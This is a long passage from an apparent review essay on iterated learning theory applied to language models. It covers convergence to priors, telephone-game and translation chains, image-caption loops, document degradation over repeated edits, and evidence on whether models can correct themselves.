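The researchers also compared three kinds of chain. In the first, each generation only imitated the last. In the second, which they call self-refine, the model also checked whether its rule explained the eight original examples and revised the rule if it found a fault. In the third, a program that could apply the rule correctly did the checking. They tried ten target rules and counted a run as successful if the final rule explained all eight examples and had the screen off.

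| Model | Chain | Original examples explained, out of 8 | Final rules with "screen off" | Target recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older GPT-3.5 | Imitation only | 4.8 | 70% | 15% |
| Older GPT-3.5 | Self-refine | 7.0 | 40% | 20% |
| Older GPT-3.5 | True interpreter | 7.7 | 80% | 45% |
| Newer GPT-3.5 | Imitation only | 5.6 | 80% | 0% |
| Newer GPT-3.5 | Self-refine | 6.6 | 95% | 35% |
| Newer GPT-3.5 | True interpreter | 7.4 | 100% | 55% |
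| Claude 3 Haiku | Imitation only | 6.4 | 90% | 30% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Self-refine | 7.0 | 60% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | True interpreter | 7.5 | 90% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Imitation only | 5.5 | 20% | 10% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | True interpreter | 6.5 | 30% | 30% |

The interpreter gave the best result for every model. Self-refinement made the rules fit the original examples better, but it clearly raised the success rate only for the newer GPT-3.5 and lowered it for Claude 3 Haiku. With ten target rules, the difference between 15% and 20% for the older GPT-3.5 means little. The self-refine chains also had an advantage over imitation because the model could look at the original examples again.

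Amplifying the planted preference helped in this test because the target rule had the screen off by design. Each target had a twin that was identical except for the screen, and both fit all eight examples, so the interpreter could not distinguish them and only the preference favoured the target. If the twin had been the right answer, the newer GPT-3.5 with the interpreter would never have found it, since all its final rules had the screen off. An outside check removes errors it can detect, but the chain still follows the prior when choosing between rules that fit the evidence equally well.

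Ren and colleagues found the same pattern when the rule was implicit. They asked models to invent acronyms in sets of 20, each time showing them the previous set. The models preferred acronyms that were common words. Without a filter, the share of common words rose to more than 90% when four to ten of the first 20 acronyms were common words, and to 44% when only two were. A filter that passed on only the rarer acronyms kept the share between 22% and 50%.

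These experiments break several assumptions of the theory, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, their checks changed the rules through written feedback instead of only excluding bad ones. In some chains, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 took turns, so the learners had different priors, but the preferences still grew. The general direction of the effect therefore seems fairly robust, at least for tasks in which researchers know which way the models lean.

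### Using chains to read out GPT-4's priors

If chains do return to a prior, researchers can run them to identify that prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, did this with GPT-4. They set the temperature to 1 to make the model behave like a sampling learner, and ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question.

A program drew the data for each round, such as a man's present age, and GPT-4 supplied only the guesses, such as his age at death. The chains are therefore cleaner than a refinement loop, where the model writes both the draft and the revision. Zhu and Griffiths chose three areas in which psychologists had already run such chains with people. These were the strength of causes, the bias of coins, and the six everyday quantities with known distributions that Lewandowsky and colleagues had used in their experiment.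 By Zhu and Griffiths' statistical test, the distributions of guesses stopped changing after one round for coins, two for life spans and eleven for film takings.

GPT-4's priors resembled people's in all three areas. The human data on causes and coins were available only as published graphs, so for those two areas the researchers could compare only the graphs' shapes. They also ran chains on when superhuman AI, zero carbon emissions and a Mars colony might be achieved. The results looked plausible but cannot yet be checked.

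The questions about causes allowed a more independent test. GPT-4 judged how strongly a protein affected a gene, given how many DNA fragments responded with and without the protein. The researchers then gave it similar new questions and tried to predict its answers from different priors. For proteins that activated the gene, predictions from the prior recovered from the chains had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, against 0.85 for a uniform prior. For proteins that blocked it, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the typical error was slightly larger with the recovered prior. The recovered prior therefore reflected something about GPT-4's leanings, but it did little to improve predictions of individual answers.

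The coin result could come from chance rather than from a prior. In each round GPT-4 saw ten flips and estimated how often the coin would land on heads, and that estimate set the odds for the next ten flips. The estimates ended up mostly near 0% or 100%, as people's do, which suggests a prior that coins are heavily biased. But if GPT-4 had just repeated the proportion it saw, the estimates would have varied by chance until a round came up all heads or all tails, and then stayed there. Starting from a fair coin, more than half of such chains would be stuck within 12 rounds.

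This is hard to rule out because, as Zhu and Griffiths note, the prior has only a weak effect on a single estimate in this task. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) uses the same task to tell which models sample their estimates and which choose them deterministically. This matters because a chain of deterministic answers, like a chain of maximising learners, can end somewhere other than the prior.

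### Models retrained on their own output

The theory may also apply when developers train a new model on text from an older one. Each model is then a learner in the chain, and its prior is whatever it tends to do before the new training. Ren and colleagues found that a model trained repeatedly on its own preferred responses wrote longer and longer answers. The growth slowed when they instructed the judging model to prefer concise responses. Two larger studies from 2026 differ on how common such growth is.

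Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran ten-generation chains with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Every learner therefore began with the same prior, and only text passed from one generation to the next.

LLaMA-2's language became more regular, as languages did in Kirby's simulations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the regularity of its English verb forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87, and regularity also rose in German and Turkish. Rare irregular verbs changed first. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly remained through all ten generations. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

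Guo and colleagues tracked how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in three generations, so an experiment that stopped there would have recorded an improvement, but the score then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When they began with artificially regular text, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. The two chains ended close together, which fits convergence to a prior, but the first was still falling at the end and may not have settled.

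The researchers then tried filtering the passages. Keeping a random 70% made no difference, and the score still fell to 0.33. When a larger model kept the 70% that did best on question answering, consistency and summarisation, the score was 0.48 after ten generations. As in the puzzle with the light, a chain could keep useful structure if something selected for it.

Some of the regularity may have a simpler cause in the sampling settings. The models generated text at a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely words at each step, so every generation lost some rare forms before the next one began learning. Guo and colleagues describe the link to Bayesian learning as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

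In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism, contempt for humanity and a mystical tone they call "bliss". "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. A separate model scored each trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

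When each cycle started from the original model and used ordinary training on chat responses, traits mostly faded or stayed the same. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples and each later one from 30 or 40, but when the first model learned from 26, the trait faded to almost nothing by the sixth cycle. Larger training sets kept traits steady, in some cases for 20 cycles. When models learned from documents instead of chats, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs.

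The few cases of growth were also hard to repeat. When the researchers started from the same first model but made new random choices, superstitious optimism grew in none of ten attempts and flattery grew in five. When they retrained the first model as well, neither grew again. Growth usually made the text worse, and one model ended up answering mostly in lucky emojis.

Traits grew reliably only under a different procedure, direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one response over another. Each cycle started from the latest model and trained it to favour its own responses over the original model's. When the researchers restarted from the original model in every cycle, the traits mostly stopped growing.

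The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Guo and colleagues followed tendencies that were probably in the original model already, such as a preference for regular forms, and a chain of fresh copies should strengthen those. Roe and colleagues planted traits that the original model mostly lacked. A planted trait is in a fresh copy's data but not in its prior, so the theory predicts that the trait will fade, and more slowly when each copy sees more examples. Most of their results follow this pattern. Continued preference training breaks the assumption of a shared prior, because each cycle's learner starts with more of the trait than the last one did.

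This explanation was proposed after the results were known, and the studies also differ in models, amounts of data and measures. A direct test would track a planted trait and a native tendency through the same chain. Self-refinement resembles the chains of fresh copies more than it resembles continued training, because every call starts from the same weights.

### How much of the theorem survives

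The exact end point is the part of the theorem most sensitive to learners' mistakes. In the earlier chain, hypothesis A has a prior of 80% and signals are right 90% of the time. If every learner who hears "b" gives A a probability five percentage points too high, the chain settles at about 83% instead of 80%. If signals are right 99% of the time, the same mistake moves the end point to 89%.

In both chains, one generation of such learners, starting from the prior, would raise the share of A by only about one percentage point. The final shift equals this one-step shift divided by the sum of the two switching probabilities, which is about 0.51 in the first chain and 0.11 in the second. Small errors therefore have the largest effect in chains that change slowly, where each learner stays close to what the last one produced. A loop that makes light edits to a long draft may be such a chain.

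A model may not have a single prior for the chain to return to. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) studied BERT, an older model that fills in a missing word from the words on both sides. BERT's predictions for different positions in a sentence need not agree, so if a chain repeatedly hides and replaces one word at a time, the sentences it ends with can depend on the order in which it updates the positions.

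They compared two ways of running such chains. One chose positions at random and kept every replacement, and the other accepted or rejected each replacement according to a score for the whole sentence. Word frequency rankings in the generated sentences had a correlation of 0.75 with those in BERT's training text under the first method and 0.48 under the second. People also found the first method's sentences more natural. Both methods used the same model, so the difference came from the procedure. The wording of a revision prompt, or a rule for keeping drafts, could similarly affect the result of a refinement loop.

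The theorem's predictions about direction hold up better. In Ren and colleagues' chains, preferences grew faster when they were stronger or the evidence was weaker, and filters changed where the chains ended. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, larger training sets preserved traits for longer. These results require only that learners have the same bias each time and lose some information at each step, not that they follow Bayes' rule exactly.

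This weakens the precise test of self-refinement proposed earlier, in which a return to the default answer distribution determines the ratio of the correction rate to the error-introduction rate. If a loop ends a few points above single-attempt accuracy, checking may have helped, but a slightly imperfect Bayesian learner could produce the same gain. If it ends a few points below, the cause may be small errors in updating rather than a harmful critic.

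## What happens when the original question or source is kept or lost

In the chains that Griffiths and Kalish analysed, each learner saw only what the previous learner had produced. Most self-refinement loops also show the model the original question in every round, so the model keeps access to evidence that those chains lose after the first step. This is the biggest weakness in the analogy between the two. In some pipelines, though, each model receives only the latest text, as in those chains.

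### Learners who also see the world

Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, asked whether knowledge can build up along a chain of learners if each one also gets new data from the world. They compared learners who pass on examples, which the next learner cannot tell apart from real observations, with learners who pass on a full posterior, the probability of every hypothesis.

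Later learners who receive examples from earlier ones end up, on average, where a lone learner with the same amount of real data would. If learners instead pass on their full posteriors, the chain converges on the truth, however little data each learner receives, because each one inherits the information from all earlier observations.

In the earlier example with two hypotheses, A has a prior of 0.8, B has a prior of 0.2, and signals are right 90% of the time. Suppose B is true and each learner hears one signal from the world and one from the previous learner. A lone learner with only the world's signal would adopt B about 63% of the time. In the chain, that rate settles at about 57%, however long the chain runs. The two figures differ because one signal is a poor sample of the world, and the result is only approximate for such small samples. If each learner instead starts from the previous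 learner's posterior, the tenth has in effect heard ten signals from the world. Typically nine of them would favour B, which makes B about 11 million times as likely as A.

Beppu and Griffiths also ran the experiment with people, who had to learn how one quantity depended on another. As Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014) recount in *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony*, groups that passed on their whole theory of the relationship eventually learned the correct one, while groups that passed on only examples did no better than individuals who learned from the world alone.

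A draft in a self-refinement loop falls between these two messages, because it is a complete answer but rarely gives the probability of every alternative. Whalen and colleagues tested a message of this kind with 927 people recruited online. Each person decided which of eight blocks were "blickets". They saw two, four or six of the blocks placed on a machine that lit up 90% of the time for a blicket and 10% of the time for other blocks. They also saw the previous person's answer for all eight. Each chain had 10 to 30 people.

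Errors fell over the first few people in a chain and then levelled off in most conditions, as the researchers' model had predicted. The gain in accuracy depended on how complicated the rule was and how many blocks each person saw tested. Receiving someone else's complete answer therefore helped, but the benefit stopped growing well before the end of the longer chains.

Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, disputes the claim that knowledge accumulates only when learners communicate their beliefs. Bryson argues that nobody could then explain how people first acquired the ability to communicate beliefs, and points out that Kirby's simulated languages accumulated structure without such communication. This is a fair objection to the general claim, but making a language easier to learn is a different kind of gain from making a belief more accurate.

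The result about full posteriors does not carry over to a self-refinement loop, because the question provides the same evidence each time. Suppose the only signal from the world wrongly favoured A. A learner who heard it once would give A a probability of about 97%. If a chain of learners passed on their posteriors and counted the same signal again at each of ten steps, the last learner would consider A more than ten billion times as likely as B. A model that rereads the question and also trusts the confidence of its last draft could make the same mistake, becoming more confident in its answer without any new evidence.

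### How a chain can keep what it was taught

In *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, Perfors and Navarro (2011) questioned the assumption in Griffiths and Kalish's original proof that a language implies nothing about which events are common. Perfors and Navarro let the events themselves count as evidence about the language. If people mostly see very small and very large objects, for example, a language with one word for each group becomes more plausible.

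Under this change, the chain no longer ends at the prior. It ends approximately at

π(h) = Σ P(h | x) Q(x),

where *x* is a set of events and Q(x) is the probability that the world produces it. This is the posterior that a learner would have after seeing the events but hearing no words, averaged over the events that might occur. The derivation requires each learner to see a representative sample. If learners see no events at all, the formula gives the prior again.

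They tested this with squares that varied in size and shade. The first person in each chain learned 36 random three-letter words, one for each square. Each later person learned the previous person's words for half of the squares, then named all 36. In one condition the sizes fell into two clusters, in another the shades did, and in a third both varied evenly. Each condition had two chains of 20 people.

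The number of words dropped quickly in every condition, but the surviving words followed the clusters. The researchers scored how well the final words matched a division by size or by shade, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. When sizes were clustered, the score was 0.70 for size and 0.08 for shade. When shades were clustered, it was 0.07 for size and 0.70 for shade. Both scores were near zero in the even condition. Two chains per condition is a small sample, but a fixed prior alone cannot explain opposite results from the same kind of participants. Every participant could see the squares, even though the first person's words had disappeared.

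A chain can also resist forgetting if the messages grow longer. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, imagine a speaker of Quenya, a language invented by J.R.R. Tolkien, who teaches it to an English speaker, who then teaches another English speaker, and so on. If every course has the same length, Quenya eventually disappears. They proved that it can survive indefinitely if the courses lengthen very slowly. To keep the probability of loss below ε at every point in the chain, it is enough for learner number *t* to receive

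(4/d²)(ln(t/ε) + C)

examples, where *d* measures how easily examples distinguish the original language from its closest rival and C is a constant that depends on the prior and the number of languages.

In the two-hypothesis example, suppose the first learner is taught B and every later learner should still hold B with a probability of at least 95%. By the formula, the first learner then needs 34 signals, the tenth 48, the hundredth 62 and the thousandth 77. Fewer would probably be enough, since the proof uses generous bounds. With only one signal per learner, the chain would end with an 80% probability of A.

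The extra examples come from the previous learner, not from the world, so they preserve whatever the first learner was taught, true or false. A summary or translation cannot keep growing like this. Showing the source again in each round would be a simpler protection, since it takes no more space in the thousandth round than in the first. Chazelle and Wang also say that the classic experiments fail if one person plays all the roles, because that person remembers the start. A loop that keeps every earlier draft in one conversation similarly keeps the start available to the model.

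### The same question in every round

When the model is given the question at every step of the loop, its default answer distribution, P(h | question), replaces the prior in the convergence theorem. The same proof applies as long as each draft depends only on the answer the previous learner chose, so an idealised loop of sampling learners converges to that distribution.

If the loop hides the question after the first round, the model instead drifts toward the prior it had before reading any question. In the earlier film example, this would move the rating from 2 toward 7.

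A model can lose a correct answer during refinement even when it still sees the question. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time when it answers once. In each round, it keeps its draft with probability 0.5 and otherwise answers again from scratch. A correct draft then becomes wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and a wrong draft becomes correct with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

| Round | Right, if the first draft is correct | Right, if the first draft is wrong |
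|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% |
| 2 | 55% | 30% |
| 3 | 47.5% | 35% |
| 5 | 41.9% | 38.8% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 40.0% |

Keeping the original question stops answers from drifting off topic, but it doesn't protect a correct draft any more than a wrong one. If a user asks such a model to improve an answer ten times, the chance of a correct result is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong.

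This calculation assumes that the model uses the draft only to see which answer the previous round chose. In a real critique step, the model can also test the draft, for instance by putting a proposed solution back into the equation. Whether a draft survives then depends partly on whether it is correct, not only on how likely the model was to write it. If such a test blocked half the changes from right to wrong, the error-introduction rate would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 and accuracy would settle at 57% instead of 40%. If a faulty critic instead blocked half the changes from wrong to right, accuracy would settle at 25%.

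### Telephone games with stories

Pipelines that pass on only the latest text most closely resemble the classic chain. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, a human-written text and one of three instructions: rephrase it without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new text, or continue it. Each output went to a new copy of the same model with the same instruction, for 50 steps. They used 20 starting texts and ran each chain five times.

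They scored every version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicted the final value from the initial one:

final = I + s × initial.

The chain preserves differences between the starting texts if *s* is 1 and erases them if *s* is 0. The researchers define the attractor's strength as 1 − *s* and its position as *I*/(1 − *s*), the value that the line maps to itself. Suppose a text with a reading difficulty of 10 ends at 12 and one with a difficulty of 20 ends at 14. Then *s* is 0.2 and *I* is 10, so the attractor has a strength of 0.8 and a position of 12.5.

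Toxicity had the strongest attractors and fell very quickly to nearly zero. Texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Positivity, for example, stayed close to its original distribution when models rephrased. A higher temperature strengthened the attractors for rephrasing and taking inspiration, but not for continuing.

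Toxicity after one step was a poor predictor of toxicity after later steps. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but Llama's was much less toxic after nine. An ordinary test with a single reply would have ranked Mistral as less toxic.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor in every condition, but by their definition any slope between −1 and 1 implies one, so differences in the attractors' strength are more informative than their presence. The researchers avoid calling the attractors priors because they do not want to assume that language models have priors in the way that people do.

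Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tested which parts of a story survive repeated summarising. They took stories from five experiments with people and asked an early 2023 version of ChatGPT to summarise each story, then its own summary, for three steps in all. They ran each chain five times and preregistered their predictions.

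| Content | Compared with | Advantage in the share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Fits gender stereotypes | Goes against them | 6 points |
| Negative | Positive | 12 points |
| Social, such as gossip | Not social | 32 points |
| About threats | Other statements about a product | 52 points |

The model also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively. In one story, a man takes an old woman's bag, and a summary could describe him as either a helper or a thief. People showed broadly the same preferences in the original experiments, which suggests that the model learned them from human-written text.

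Most of the change happened in the first summary, and the next two steps repeated nearly the same version, so a single call was enough to reveal the model's preferences. Some loss was expected because the prompt asked for a shorter text and allowed the model to omit information. The evidence for a bias comes from which details the model kept. Later steps could not have corrected the selection because the omitted details were no longer in the prompt.

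### Repeated translation

Translation is a stricter test because a translator should not omit anything. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. The texts were 150 news articles, 150 passages from book summaries and 150 passages from film scripts, each 100 to 200 words long. To measure factual accuracy, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each English version into single statements and check them against the original.

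One article originally described a lorry driver who was fined because his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After Llama 3.1 8B had translated it into Thai and back ten times, the driver in the article had been replaced by a bus, which was fined $50,000 because a large rock fell off it. After fifty round trips, the bus received $50,000 in compensation, and there had been an explosion. After a hundred, a small car received the money.

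The rate at which facts were lost depended heavily on the language. On news articles, Llama 3.1 8B lost facts about 4.5 times as fast through Thai as through French, and Mistral 7B more than five times as fast. Losses were also fairly slow through German and Dutch, while Vietnamese and Chinese fell in between. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this partly to how much text in each language was in the models' training data. In chains that passed through several languages and alternated between models, 5% to 8% of the statements still agreed with the original after ten rounds, and about 4% did after 100.

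Two changes slowed the loss. A prompt that told the model not to add, omit or alter any details preserved more facts than a bare request to translate, and lowering the temperature also helped. On 30 articles translated through French, accuracy at a temperature near zero dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, whereas it kept falling at temperature 1. This is probably because a nearly deterministic model soon reaches a text that it translates back into the same words, so the text stops changing and the errors from the first two rounds remain.

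The falling scores show that a text has moved away from its source, but not whether it has moved toward the model's prior. If models pulled every article toward typical news, different articles should have become more alike, but the researchers did not measure this. A story in which a small car receives compensation after hitting a rock is hardly more typical than one in which a lorry driver pays a fine. At least in this case, the changes look more like accumulated errors than a shift toward what the model expected.

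### Paraphrases that alternate between two versions

Wording can start to repeat even when meaning largely survives. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. Although a sentence of ordinary length has a huge number of possible paraphrases, the models soon alternated between two versions. In one example from GPT-4o-mini, the filibuster was a "safeguard" in the seventh and ninth versions and a "protection" in the eighth, and the rest of the sentence alternated in the same way.

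To measure this, the researchers compared each version with the one two rounds earlier and calculated the share of characters that would have to change to make them match. They subtracted the average share from 1 to get a score, where 1 would be a perfect two-step cycle. The score was 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B. The pattern also appeared when models polished a paragraph (0.86), clarified it (0.83) or translated it back and forth (0.87). It was weaker when they switched between informal and formal style (0.65).

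The theorem about chains of learners assumes that a chain does not cycle with a fixed period, so these chains violate one of its conditions. The instruction may cause the cycles, because a model that must reword its input cannot return it unchanged. It produces the next most natural wording instead, and rewording that leads back to the first. The procedure also encouraged cycling, because the software generated ten candidates in every round and kept the most probable one, which makes the model behave more like a maximising learner than a sampling one.

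Neither choosing one of four prompts at random in each round nor alternating between four models broke the cycle. The other models' paraphrases also became more predictable to Llama 3 8B over the rounds, so different models seem to favor much of the same wording. A higher temperature did make the versions vary more.

Each sentence settled into alternating between its own two versions, and the models with the strongest cycles tended to preserve meaning best. This convergence is milder than a return to one general prior. The model moves toward the wording it is most likely to use for a particular idea, so a reader who cares only about the content may lose little.

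### Images and captions

Chains that alternate between pictures and words lose much more, because a short caption cannot describe everything in an image. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025, *Patterns*) connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to the model LLaVA. The generator drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it, and the generator drew a new picture from the description. The researchers ran 700 such chains for 100 rounds each, with varied prompts and seven temperature settings.

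The chains ended at 12 kinds of image, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. One starting prompt, which PetaPixel quoted in *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025), described someone alone in nature finding an eight-page book in a forgotten language. According to Scimex's summary, *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*, the researchers saw the same convergence with four image generators, four describing models and longer prompts. More randomness did not prevent the convergence.

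In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the images became stable after about 100, but some chains switched to a different generic subject several hundred rounds later. This resembles a chain that no longer depends on its starting point and samples from a stationary distribution, staying in each common state for a long time. Hintze attributes the subjects mainly to the training data, which contain many pictures of things people like to photograph.

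These chains give the best evidence of any pipeline here for a return to a prior. Hintze and colleagues measured where the chains ended as well as how far they had moved, and very different prompts led to the same few kinds of picture. Comparing those pictures with what the same generator produces from an empty prompt would test the explanation more directly.

Researchers can miss this drift if they compare only neighbouring images. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports that the similarity between successive images in such a loop was generally above 0.75 from the second round on, where 1 means identical, and cites this stability as a reason to run a single round in its main experiments. But small steps in one direction can add up. In *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), chains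 that began with photographs of toilets were the most stable of six categories by measures of similarity, yet fewer than 40% of the images contained a toilet from the tenth generation on. Fire hydrants disappeared in the same way, while people, elephants, trains and apples did not.

### Documents that models edit repeatedly

The models in most of these experiments are now old, and the tasks are somewhat artificial. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 newer and older models on office work. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes, music notation and computer code, and wrote editing tasks that can be undone. For example, one task splits an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, and its reverse merges them into one file in date order. A model that made no mistakes would return exactly the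 original document after doing a task and then its reverse.

The model made each edit in a new session, where it saw the current document and some related files but never the original. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, a program compared the result with the original. Each field had its own program, so changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms did not lower the score, while changing it to 800 grams lowered it a lot.

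| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average. Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 were almost equal after two edits but 16 points apart after 20, so a short test again predicted the long run poorly. When Laban and colleagues extended the runs to 100 edits, the loss slowed but continued, and GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7%.

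The averages declined smoothly, much like a process approaching a stationary distribution, but individual documents did not. Many round trips were nearly perfect, and about 80% of the total loss came from occasional drops of at least 10 points at once, often 10 to 30. A steady pull toward a prior would produce many small changes in one direction, so it does not explain most of this loss. The risk of a large drop also seems to have varied between documents. Gemini had one in 6.5% of first round trips. If every document had faced that risk ten times, about 49% of the runs would have had at least one large drop, but only 38% did.

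Some results fit the idea that unusual content is less likely to survive. Models did better with code and with repetitive, highly structured files, and worse with documents full of varied words. In Python, 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98% after 20 edits. But developers train models heavily on code, so the models may be better at editing it for that reason.

The loss was much slower on shorter documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files raised its score from 71.5% to 77.8%. All four models that used tools for reading, writing and running code scored lower with them, although the researchers tried only a basic set-up.

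The GPT models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months, and newer models now exist, so the losses have probably shrunk further. But even a more accurate model cannot restore what an earlier session deleted, because its prompt does not include the original.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied only whether the source stayed in view. The pipelines that hid it lost a great deal, but they also used different models, tasks and instructions from the loops that kept it. Kim's loop kept the image of each table in view for seven rounds of rewriting, and the average score on financial tables fell by only two points. The self-refine chains in Ren and colleagues' puzzle kept the original examples in view but added a step to check the rule. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a study of models trained repeatedly on their own text, hypothesizes that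 including the original passage could prevent decline.

A direct test would have one model repeatedly revise its own summaries of a set of articles, using the same instruction throughout. In one group of chains, the model would have both its latest summary and the article. In a second, it would have only the summary. In a third, it would have the summary and an unrelated article of the same length, because extra text can itself harm the output, as the irrelevant files did in Laban and colleagues' experiment. For comparison, the model would also write new summaries from the articles alone. Summaries suit this test better than reversible edits because, with reversible edits, a model given the original document could simply copy it.

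The articles should contain some facts the model would predict and some it would not, such as a man still working at 96. Researchers could check which facts are which beforehand by asking the model to fill them in without the article. They should also plant errors in some of the first summaries.

If repeated revision without the article pulls summaries toward the model's prior, surprising facts should disappear faster than predictable ones, and the model should correct planted errors only where it would have guessed the truth. If the summaries only accumulate damage, both kinds of fact should disappear at similar rates. When the model can see the article, planted errors should become rarer until the summaries are about as accurate as fresh ones, unless checking makes them more accurate than that or revision itself does harm. Showing the article only every fifth round would also reveal how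 much damage builds up between viewings and how much of it the model can repair when it sees the article again.

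## Whether models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones

Showing the model the question in every round doesn't protect a correct draft unless the model can recognise that the draft is correct.

### Early gains that relied on an answer key

Some early studies relied on the answer key when they reported that models improved their reasoning by reviewing it. Huang and colleagues compared review with and without the key on several tests, using up to two rounds.

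| Model and test | First answers right | After review, with the key | After two rounds, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, questions that combine several facts | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Random guessing would have produced much of the gain on the common-sense test. Each question has five options, so once the first choice is known to be wrong, two different random guesses among the other four will include the right answer half the time. Correcting half of its wrong answers would have raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the answer key.

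Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the review instruction with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and none made the models more accurate than they were on their first answers.

Other gains came from a poor first instruction. Huang and colleagues reran the prompts from *Self-Refine* on a task that asks for a text containing a given list of words, and revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the requirements from the feedback prompt into the first instruction, the first attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

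Kamoi and colleagues looked for these flaws across the literature. They concluded that no study had reliably shown models correcting themselves through prompting alone in general tasks, except where answers are unusually easy to check. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check the list by answering a separate question about where each person was born. The survey also found that models revise well when they receive reliable feedback, so the main difficulty was producing that feedback.

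### Finding a fault and fixing it

In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested models' ability to find errors separately from their ability to fix them. They gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, maths and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met all of them. The models had up to five turns per problem. In one condition they received no feedback and could stop early, and in the other they received feedback after each turn on which criteria they had missed.

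| Model | Passed on the first turn | On the fifth, alone | On the fifth, told what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

The larger models could fix most faults that someone pointed out, but they barely improved without that help. When told about only half of the criteria they had missed, the models generally met those but still had trouble with the rest. This suggests that the main weakness was finding faults. The smallest models were also poor at fixing them.

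But the feedback gave the models more than the location of their mistakes. Lee and colleagues had models write most of the checklists from reference answers, so a criterion could reveal part of the answer or a requirement that the question had not stated. When they gave Gemini the whole checklist without saying which criteria its answer had missed, its pass rate rose from 29.5% to 70.7% after one revision and to 75.8% by the fifth turn. Gemini could evidently compare its answer with explicit criteria and repair it. Much of its difficulty may have been knowing what a complete answer needed, which isn't quite the same as overlooking an error.

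The strict scoring also makes the first answers look worse than they were. An answer with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria passes only 35% of the time.

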